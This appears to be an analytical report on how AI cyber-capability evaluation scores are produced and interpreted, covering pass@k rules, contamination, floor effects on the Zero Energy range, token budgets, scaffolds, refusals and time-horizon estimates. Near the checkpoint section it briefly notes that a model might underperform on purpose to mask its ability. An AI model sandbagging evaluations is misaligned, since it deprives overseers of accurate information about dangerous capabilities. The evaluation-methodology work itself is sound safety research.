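The rise from 27% to 76% measures progress only if OpenAI scored both models by the same rule, which the percentages alone don't establish. OpenAI had counted twelve attempts per task for its earlier models o3 and o4-mini. A model with a 27% chance of solving each task on a single attempt has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in twelve (its pass@12), so a switch from one attempt to twelve could produce the whole increase without any change in the model. The switch would make no difference if the model always solved the same 27% of tasks and never solved the others.

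If the rule did stay the same, the odds of success rose almost ninefold in three months. A second ninefold rise would have taken the score from 76% to about 96%, and a third to between 99% and 100%. These three equal improvements would appear as gains of 49, 20 and 3 points, so a reader might think progress was slowing.

OpenAI had used both retired tests to assess whether models reached its High level. The tests could still be useful for a small or cheap model, where a low score would be evidence that the model was some distance below High. For a model like Astra, the relevant level was Critical, and a perfect score on tests designed for High would have provided almost no evidence about that level.

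### ExploitBench and contamination

OpenAI's replacement tests include ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build a working exploit. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, called capability flags, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code.

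Each flaw's score pools five attempts. If any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution, the flaw scores 100%. Otherwise the score is the number of different flags the five attempts earned between them, divided by 16. If one attempt earns flags 1 to 6 and another earns 1 to 4 plus 7 and 8, the flaw scores 8/16, although neither attempt earned more than six flags. The benchmark score is the average over the 41 flaws.

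Astra scored 100%, GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 70%. Because the score pools attempts at each flaw, Astra could reach 100% without succeeding on every attempt. If it had the same chance at every flaw, a solve rate of 41% per attempt would give it a 5% chance of succeeding at least once on each of the 41 flaws. Its real rate is probably well above that, since OpenAI also recorded 100% at the lowest reasoning effort it tested.

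A high score can overstate a model's ability if the test is contaminated, meaning that the answers, or something close to them, were in the model's training data. The score is then not a reliable lower bound on the model's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated Astra's result. In one task, after failing to exploit the flaw it had been given, Astra recalled a different published flaw, worked out an attack on it and achieved arbitrary code execution.

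It is debatable whether this should count as a success. Attackers often use published flaws against systems that haven't been updated, so a model that can recall those flaws is dangerous in itself. But OpenAI's Critical threshold is about finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in hardened systems, and remembering an old flaw is weak evidence that a model can do that.

OpenAI therefore built a refreshed version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. During the runs, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

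The fall from 100% to 39% may not be due to contamination alone, because the tasks and apparently the scoring changed too. The refreshed version includes official Chrome releases, while the original does not use a full browser. The scoring also seems stricter. OpenAI describes the results as rates of arbitrary code execution, and 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, so the score can't be a count of flaws exploited at least once. It is probably an average over repeated attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance at each flaw on every attempt, it would exploit about 92% of the flaws at least once in five attempts, and the scoring rule alone could explain most of the fall. If Astra always succeeded on some flaws and never on others, pooling five attempts would still give 39%, and the fall would have to come from contamination or harder tasks. Publishing the results for each flaw would show which case is closer to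 the truth.

OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns (steps in the model's working loop) and says that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's success rate was therefore seven times Sol's under the first conditions and a little over three times under the second. When scores are near zero, a few extra successes can double them, so ratios such as "seven times better" depend heavily on those few successes.

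Some suites also have a highest possible score below 100%. A few of the 20 recent flaws may not permit arbitrary code execution under the test's rules. If half of them didn't, the highest possible score would be 50%, and Astra's 39% would be close to it. Grading errors can also lower the maximum. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests finding flaws in JavaScript engines, OpenAI found that the public grader often couldn't trace a model's discovery to its cause. This limited scores regardless of the models' ability, so OpenAI replaced that part of the grading with an AI agent that audits each solution. A developer that sees scores level off at 85% should check the remaining tasks for these problems before concluding that they are too hard.

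### Zero Energy

The most striking floor effect so far comes from Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it has no deliberate weak route for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

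GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt at the range. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and a twelfth ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Sol's failures gave no warning of this because they could not show how close it was to succeeding. The risk of failure accumulates over a long attack, so a model with an independent 80% chance of success at each of 30 steps completes the whole attack about once in 800 attempts. At 90% per step it completes 4% of attempts, and at 99% about 74%. Improving from 80% to 90% per step halves a model's error rate, but the improved model would still fail twelve runs in a row 59% of the time, leaving testers with a score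 of zero both before and after the improvement. On any long task scored only on completion, the score stays near zero across a wide range of ability, then rises steeply over a narrow range.

According to Thesis9, the institute notes that Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Its score of zero is an upper bound on Sol's performance only under those test conditions, and a determined attacker might choose others.

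The mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no login credentials, so they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would be. That makes Astra's success less impressive. If Sol had the same access, its failure is stronger evidence of a limit, because the task was easier than intended.

The jump from 0% to 100% also gives little idea of how much better Astra is. If Sol failed a dozen runs, its true solve rate could be as high as 22%, and GPT-6 Astra's could be as low as 76%. That would be an elevenfold rise in the odds of success. The true figure could just as well be a thousandfold, since neither model's odds have a limit on the far side. Suites on which both models score in the middle give actual estimates:

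| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 times |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% | 3.5 times |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% | 3.9 times |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 times |
| Atomic vulnerability research, average | 85% | 100% | no estimate |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | no estimate |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% | no estimate |

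The tests cover different skills and use different scoring rules, so there is no reason to expect their estimates to agree. But the four estimates suggest a large and fairly broad improvement, smaller than the Zero Energy result implies but much larger than the 15-point difference on the Atomic Challenges. Irregular says the differences on the Atomic Challenges were smaller because both models already did well on many of them.

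ExploitGym, with 869 challenges, gives the most precise of these estimates. A challenge counts as solved only if the model runs code on the target and a judge confirms that it used the intended flaw, which excludes detours like the one Astra took on ExploitBench. If the challenges were independent, the 12-point difference between the models would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. Many of them involve the same software, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

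When models solve a range every time, testers can still compare how much time and money each solution takes. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and $429. Their success rates can't separate the two models, but the newer one needed well under half the time and money. Slater also wants new benchmarks to record how much effort an attack requires. These measures matter for a threshold about scaling up attacks, such as OpenAI's High level. They are weaker evidence of whether a model could break into a harder target, because a model that solves one network faster and more cheaply may still fail on another.

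### Partial credit

When models solve almost nothing, partial credit recovers some information by counting how far a model got before it failed, as the step averages on The Last Ones do. The blog monkfrom.earth describes a chart of these averages from the institute in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 finish far fewer steps than GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. If only completed attacks counted, it would take many more runs to detect a difference between models that rarely complete one.

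The number of steps a model completes is a poor guide to how close it is to completing them all. Suppose two models each average 16 of 32 steps. One always gets stuck at step 17, and the other finishes the whole attack half the time and fails at the first step the other half. They get the same partial credit, but only the second is dangerous as an autonomous attacker on this network. If the first model can already do everything after step 17, learning to pass that step could take its completion rate from 0% to 100% in one release.

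The results on The Last Ones suggest that its steps are not equally hard. If they were, and a run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete the range about 21% of the time, and one that averaged 22 would complete it about 46% of the time. Both models tested fell short of these rates: Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and was not credited with a completion, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished 3 of 10 attempts. With so few runs, the shortfall could be due to chance or to a few difficult steps late in the attack.

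Step counts are even less comparable between ranges. GPT-5.5 sometimes completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones but never completed Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial system, which has only 7 steps according to monkfrom.earth. A model six steps from the end of one range may be closer to finishing than a model one step from the end of another.

Partial credit can also make a model look more capable than it is. On ExploitBench, a model can earn 15 of the 16 flags for a flaw, or 94%, without fully exploiting it. Sol's score of 78.5% could in principle come from a model that built no working exploit, or from one that fully exploited 32 of the 41 flaws and earned only about three flags in total on the other nine. Turing, a company that sells AI training data and tests, objects to partial credit because an agent's work can look convincing before it is finished, for instance when an exploit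 works only in the session that produced it. Turing's CyberStrike benchmark therefore grades completed results.

That objection is strongest for thresholds about autonomous attacks and weaker for thresholds about helping skilled human attackers, who could finish the work themselves. Reporting both the completion rate and the partial score would serve both kinds of threshold. For ExploitBench, that would mean giving the number of flaws a model fully exploited and the average share of flags it captured.

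Partial credit is hardest to apply to the tests where it would be most useful. Testers can count steps on The Last Ones because they designed the route. Nobody laid out a route in advance for Zero Energy or for FrontierCyber's real systems, so testers have no list of steps to count. They could instead record general milestones, such as obtaining a first password or reaching a protected part of the network, but a model might pass several of them on a route that can't succeed, or succeed without passing them.

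The institute's plan for the next version of Zero Energy avoids some of these difficulties. The new version will test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. A model that can't break in would score zero from the first, but testers could still learn from the second what it would do once inside. Each result would be a completion rate, so no one would have to decide how much a step is worth.

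## How test conditions move the score

Even on a suite of suitable difficulty, a score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. If an attacker could give the model better conditions than the testers did, the score is too low, and repeating the test under the same conditions will not correct it.

### Random error and bias

Random error differs from one repetition of a test to the next, so it averages out as testers add attempts or tasks. Bias moves every repetition in the same direction, so more testing doesn't remove it. Suppose an attacker could get a model to solve a task 40% of the time, but the testers allow so few tokens that it succeeds in only 25% of their attempts. With ten attempts, the standard error is about 14 points, and a 95% interval will usually include 40%. With 1,000 attempts, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the interval runs from about 22% to 28% and almost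 certainly excludes 40%.

The two errors combine as

typical error = √(standard error² + bias²)

The bias here is 15 points, so a hundred times as many attempts reduce the typical error only from about 20 points to 15.

Most biases from test conditions lower the score, because there are more ways for a model to fail a task it can do than to pass one it can't. It may run out of tokens, lack a tool, refuse the task or be stopped by a broken server. A score that is too low makes the model look further from the threshold than it is, so these errors tend to make developers less cautious than they should be.

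Some conditions raise the score instead. For example, Thesis9 describes a set-up mistake that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute notes that its earlier ranges did not penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm. That could matter a great deal on a real network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

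### Budgets of 50 million tokens

Testers cap the token budget to control costs and keep results comparable. A cap has little effect on the score if the model stops making progress before reaching it, as earlier models often did. They lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly added cost.

This changed with models released around November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during that month on some of their own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually set. Older models also gained from the larger budgets, but less.

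A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it needs a way to carry information through such a long attempt. AISI used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of the record so the model can keep working. Without compaction, a larger budget might have made little difference.

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 50 million let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. These longer attempts still cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

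AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to measure the success rates precisely. It also couldn't fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. But with the same type of scaffold, newer models gained more from a large budget than older ones did, which suggests that the gain depends at least partly on the model.

### Multiplying the budget by ten

AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. In other words, the score rises with the logarithm of the budget:

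score = a + b × log₁₀(budget)

As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points from a 25-fold larger budget. Since log₁₀ 25 is about 1.4, b, the gain per tenfold increase in budget, is 25/1.4, or about 18 points. Increasing the budget from 2 million to 20 million tokens would therefore raise the score from 5% to about 23%.

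That is a 5.6-fold rise in the odds of success. On the four suites that allow a usable comparison, GPT-6 Astra's odds were 1.7 to 5.8 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who used a tenth of an attacker's budget could therefore underestimate a model by about as much as a new generation of models adds.

The formula can hold only over a limited range, because in this example it gives a score of zero at about 1 million tokens and scores above 100% at very large budgets. Testers who use it to predict scores at untested budgets are assuming that the model won't encounter a task it can't solve with any number of tokens.

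### Larger budgets on cyber ranges

Larger token budgets also raise scores on longer attacks. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, and they saw no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved progress by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

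With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. The AI Security Institute later reported that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens. That is about 63% more, close to the study's largest gain of 59%, which was probably for the same model.

Raising the token budget tenfold gave Opus 4.6 about six more steps, while eighteen months of new models had added about eight at the smaller budget. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, according to AISI. If the average kept rising by six steps with every tenfold increase, reaching all 32 would take about 400 times that budget, or about $34,000 per run. A single step that the model can't do would invalidate this extrapolation. But plenty of attackers could afford that sum, so testers shouldn't assume attackers will stop at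 a test's budget.

Larger budgets didn't make up for every weakness. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and no run got past the third.

### Whether a score has levelled off

Testers can check whether a token budget is large enough by recording how many tokens each successful attempt took and plotting the share of attempts that had succeeded by each token count. If the curve is still rising at the end of the budget, the budget is limiting the score.

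*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The models were tested on 71 of the institute's capture-the-flag challenges, with five attempts per challenge, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers counted a curve as rising if its slope near the cap was at least one point per tenfold increase in budget. With 355 attempts per model, two additional successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens would meet that standard. The finding is good evidence that the models were still improving at 50 million tokens, but it doesn't mean that another tenfold increase would add much.

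On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, apparently because it couldn't get any further. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score, but the institute saw the earlier checkpoint still improving at 100 million tokens. Folkerts and colleagues saw no plateau on the same range, but they tested neither checkpoint.

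A flat curve can also come from another limit, such as a cap on turns or a timeout. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) estimates how budgets affect Cybench scores by calculating what finished runs would have scored under a lower cap. The runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, already had a low cap, so they contained hardly any later progress to measure, and the model appeared to gain almost nothing from a larger budget.

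Testers can't use results from another field to correct a cyber score, because the effect of a larger token budget varies so much. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark.

Scores also depend on how testers divide tokens among attempts. On TerminalBench, where models work in a command line much as they do in hacking tasks, models on average solved 72% of tasks at least once in ten attempts sharing 10 million tokens, and 66% in one attempt with all 10 million. Opus 4.6, however, did better with the single long attempt. Newer models generally gained less from being restarted, so testing them with many short attempts may miss what they could do in a long one.

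### Scaffolds

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what the best available methods could get it to do. The token cap and the scaffold both contribute to it. Much of the evidence on scaffolds comes from programming. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study that put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% on one programming benchmark with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

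Newer models may depend less on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, found that GPT-4o's scores on a programming benchmark ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, but the odds of success also varied less. Between the lowest and highest scores, they rose about 2.1-fold for GPT-4o and 1.3-fold for the Claude models.

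On a harder benchmark, though, the choice of scaffold made a large difference. Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), where "harness" means scaffold. That is a gap of 9.5 points, and the paper notes that researchers often report gains of 2 to 4 points as real advances in models.

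Adding features to a scaffold doesn't reliably raise a model's score. The survey found that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen basic tools could do nearly as well as a full-featured one. Testers can't tell from a scaffold's complexity how much of a model's ability it brings out, so they have to try several scaffolds.

### Beam's scores

Reflection faced this problem when it tested Beam, its first open-weight model. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results on 50 private capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, of which 40 came from the Atomic Challenges and 10 from CyScenarioBench. Irregular rated 14 of the 50 easy, 21 medium, 14 hard and one expert. Beam could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge.

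Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the medium ones and none at expert level. On the hard challenges, where each model in the group solved between one and six, Beam had the second-highest count. Reflection ran the tests with its own scaffold, Mirror, which it hadn't tuned for hacking, and it says a stronger scaffold would probably raise Beam's scores. Reflection still concludes that Beam is far from being an autonomous attacker, because success falls steeply from medium to hard challenges.

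Beam's results on the easy challenges are a reason to doubt that the scaffold made so little difference. Beam missed five of them, while most of the models in the comparison solved all or nearly all, yet it did comparatively well on the hard ones. Its skills may be uneven, but an awkward scaffold, or something else unrelated to ability, could have produced the same pattern by stopping some of the attempts. If that obstacle also kept Beam from solving 5 in every 14 of the medium challenges it could otherwise have solved, its score on them without the obstacle would have been about 16 instead of 10 or 11.

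Reflection rates the cyber risk partly by comparing Beam with other open-weight models. A scaffold that lowers every model's score equally distorts that comparison less than it distorts a judgement about an absolute threshold, such as OpenAI's High level. The elicitation gap is still a serious concern for an open-weight model, because people can keep building better scaffolds for it and the developer can't withdraw it.

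### Refusals

Many developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a refused challenge usually counts as a failure. If a model refuses a share f of attempts and would solve the rest with probability p, its observed solve rate is

(1 − f) × p

On one of Reflection's biology tests, Beam refused 4.9% of the questions and answered 37.9% correctly. Reflection reports an accuracy of 39.8% when refusals are excluded, which is about 37.9% divided by 0.951. This corrected score estimates what Beam would have scored without refusals only if the refused questions were about as hard as the others.

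That assumption can fail when refusals cluster in one kind of task. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI got around this by repeating the refused tasks a few times. Repeating only the refusals keeps the result close to pass@1, but repeating ordinary failures as well would measure pass@k.

Testers can ask the developer of a closed model to switch off its safeguards. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Sol and both Astra models on Zero Energy this way. The resulting scores are the right ones for estimating a margin, since the threshold determines whether a model needs those safeguards, but they don't describe the public versions. Testers should also test open-weight models without refusals, because anyone with the weights can often easily undo refusal training, as AISI notes.

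### Broken test environments

Faults in the test environment usually lower scores, and testers have to decide how to treat the affected attempts. The institute left out a run on Zero Energy that an infrastructure fault had interrupted, which is fair because the model didn't cause the fault. Without that run, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 attempts, and the exact 95% interval for its success rate has a lower bound of about 72%. Counting the run as a failure would reduce the lower bound to about 62%.

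The case for excluding an attempt is weaker when the model contributed to the problem. In another biology test, Reflection excluded two of Beam's 30 attempts because they hit the time limit after the model repeatedly called a tool incorrectly. Beam's success rate was 82% without those attempts and would have been 77% with them.

Grading software can also bias scores. Some models in Reflection's multiple-choice tests copied a dollar sign from the answer template, so the software treated their answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign from all models' answers before grading. A fault like this affects every repetition the same way, so testers are more likely to find it by reading the records of failed attempts than by repeating the test.

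### Testing an earlier checkpoint

If a developer keeps training a model after giving outside testers a copy, the test scores are for an earlier checkpoint than the one people will use. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint had never done. The AI Security Institute concluded that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what the best models can do.

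More attempts with the old checkpoint can't show how much the model improved between that checkpoint and release. Testers can repeat part of the suite on the release version, but with only a few attempts they will detect only a large improvement. A developer that relies on the earlier results therefore needs enough margin below the threshold to cover any improvement since then.

A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case its score would understate its ability however many attempts the testers made.

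### The highest affordable budget or a fixed one

Testing at the highest affordable budget gives a better lower bound on what a model can do. If the model still fails, that is stronger evidence of a margin between it and the threshold, because the testers have ruled out a shortage of tokens up to that budget. But the affordable budget grows as prices fall and testers get more money, so a higher score this year may partly reflect a larger budget.

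A fixed budget removes that source of confusion. *CT0* (2026), a report on a specialised cybersecurity model, argues that an agent's score means little unless readers know the budget, and that testers shouldn't plot high-budget, best-of-several results on the same axis as pass@1 at a fixed budget. Testing at a fixed budget can help track whether the margin below the threshold is shrinking, but it can't show how wide that margin is for an attacker with a larger budget.

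Fixed budgets can also mislead about which model is closer to a threshold. In this invented example, one model starts with a higher score and the other makes better use of additional tokens:

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20% | 15% |
| 20 million | 25% | 35% |
| 200 million | 30% | 55% |

A developer that tested only at 2 million tokens would think B was further from the threshold than A. AISI has found that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, so a low fixed limit probably understates progress. But raising the limit doesn't always change how models compare. AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and when it raised the limit to 50 million, the open-weight models it was testing still matched the same closed models as before.

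*CT0* calls high-budget scores legitimate "upper bounds for risk governance", while McFadyen and colleagues call their own high-budget results a lower bound on what simple methods can achieve. Treating high-budget scores as lower bounds is safer when estimating the margin to a threshold, because they are the highest scores observed under those conditions, and a better scaffold or a larger budget could still exceed them.

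Testers can get most of the benefits of both policies from one set of runs. If they test at a high budget and record when each success occurs, they can calculate the score at any lower budget. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,550. The method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter cap, which may be false if it is told how many tokens it has left. It also can't provide high-budget scores for older models that testers ran only at low budgets.

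Publishing the token budget is easy, but many organisations don't do it. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of results on mathematics, medical, programming and general-knowledge benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

The thresholds don't specify a budget either, so a developer has to decide which attackers to plan for. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget per attempt grows, this cost first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because the attempts that still fail run for longer. AISI suggests that testing at the budget with the lowest cost per success can show what a model can do without overspending.

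That budget may be far too small for estimating a margin. In the earlier example, if every attempt used its whole budget, the model would use the fewest tokens per success at a budget of about 3 million tokens, where it solves only 8% of tasks. At 50 million tokens it solves 30%, but each success takes about four and a half times as many tokens. The score at the smaller budget suits a threshold about scaling up attacks on many targets, such as OpenAI's High level. A developer assessing the Critical level needs the score at the larger budget, because an attacker with one very valuable target would gladly pay for more tokens.

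## Placing scores on a common scale: human time, latent ability and reference models

Under controlled test conditions, two models' scores on the same suite are comparable, but scores from different suites have no common unit. GPT-6 Astra scored 38% on FrontierCyber and 59% on CyScenarioBench, both Irregular suites. The 21-point difference doesn't measure anything about Astra, because the first score is the share of challenges solved, the second is an average solve rate, and the two suites' tasks aren't equally hard.

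Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the scoring rules of about fifteen cyber benchmarks. AISI reports the success rate for a single attempt (pass@1) on its narrow tasks, Anthropic counts a smart contract as exploited if one of 8 attempts works, and OpenAI allows 12 attempts at a capture-the-flag challenge and 16 at a cyber range. The highest possible scores also differ. ExploitGym's designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow a full exploit, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum score, which turns a raw score of 39% into 60%.

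OpenAI has run GPT-5 and all later models on the same revised version of its capture-the-flag test, so a change in the scoring rule probably doesn't explain the rise from 27% to 76% in 2025. Scores for o3 and earlier models come from a different version, so they don't belong in the same series.

To compare results across suites, testers convert them into human working time, an estimated ability, or a position relative to a model they have already tested.

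### Reading off a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR developed the method for programming in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tester finds out how long each task takes a person, runs the model on all of them, and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

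P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the human completion time and h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the formula gives a success probability of one half. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by eᵇ, so success falls faster when the slope b is larger.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose each doubling of length halves the odds (b = 0.69). A model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours has even odds at 4 hours, so halving the length twice raises the odds to 4 to 1 and puts its 80% horizon at 1 hour. If each doubling divides the odds by only 1.5, the same model's 80% horizon is about 22 minutes.

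Testers therefore need a good estimate of the slope, which requires tasks the model usually solves as well as tasks it usually fails. For this reason, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) combined five sets of tasks, from terminal commands that take under a minute to challenges that take hours.

### AISI's doubling times

In May 2026, the AI Security Institute published 80% horizons for its narrow cyber tasks. It estimates that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. Experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates.

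The institute then fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing 5.9-fold a year.

The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But that range isn't a confidence interval, and it doesn't account for errors that affect all the models, such as wrong human times. Using METR's results, the institute calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

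Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The institute doesn't know whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

The horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are also hard to measure. When the institute resampled its tasks and runs to calculate error bars, the upper bounds for both models were very high. A fitted curve falls to 80% success at a definite point only if the model fails often enough on long tasks. Mythos Preview never failed any of the six tasks that take eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 failed attempts at only one. A random resample of a large suite omits any given task about 37% of the time. When it omits that one, GPT-5.5 has no failures on long tasks either, and the curve can cross 80% almost anywhere beyond them.

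Without the token cap, the latest models would succeed so often that the institute couldn't calculate their horizons. It accepts that the cap understates what they can do.

Errors in the human times affect horizons more than doubling times. If every recorded time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the estimated margin below a fixed threshold would be wrong by a factor of two, but the doubling time would not change. Errors confined to the longest tasks, which have few human timings, would also distort the doubling time. If the recorded times for those tasks are too long, the newest models' horizons are inflated and growth looks faster than it is.

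### Lyptus Research's estimate from seven benchmarks

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, applied the same method to 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, with time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals. Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months across leading models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 reached horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, puts the longest task at 6.8 hours.

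| | AISI | Lyptus Research |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task | 12 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Token budget | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Success rate used | 80% | 50% |
| Earlier or longer-run doubling time | 8 months | 9.8 months |
| Recent doubling time | 4.7 months | 5.7 months |

The recent doubling times are fairly close, given how much the studies differ. Comparing the horizons themselves requires the slope of each model's curve, because one study uses an 80% success rate and the other uses 50%.

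Even two 50% horizons can differ widely for reasons unrelated to the models. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) put the best models' 50% horizon at 6 minutes in June 2025, with a doubling time of about 5 months. Lyptus gave Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon 32 times as long. At that rate, the horizon would have grown only three- or fourfold between those dates. The remaining factor of eight to ten probably comes mostly from differences in tasks, human times and test methods. Peters, for example, gave each model only one attempt per task.

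The token budget also makes a large difference. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. Since 10.5 hours is longer than any task in the study, that figure is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

It may also combine the effect of a larger budget with that of a second attempt, because Lyptus re-ran only the tasks the model had failed, according to the unsigned summary. If tasks of equal length were equally hard for the model and its odds of success halved with each doubling of length, a second attempt at the old budget would have been enough to raise the horizon to about 7.5 hours.

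### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Human timings are expensive, and tasks that take people a long time aren't always hard for models. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, avoids both problems by estimating difficulty from the test results. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that model i solves task j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance. Raising ability by one unit multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, on every task. Given a table of which models solved which tasks, software finds the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable.

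This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests are linked. Suppose model A solves 80% of an easy suite, model B solves 50% of a hard one, and neither has tried the other suite. Model C has tried both, solving 50% of the easy suite and 20% of the hard one. If the tasks within each suite are equally hard, C's odds of success are four times higher on the easy suite than on the hard one. B has even odds on the hard suite, so its odds on the easy suite would be 4 to 1, or 80%, which matches A's score. A and B are therefore equally able, although their scores are 30 points apart. The comparison assumes that C is typical, and it would fail if, for example, C were unusually weak at the kind of task in the hard suite.

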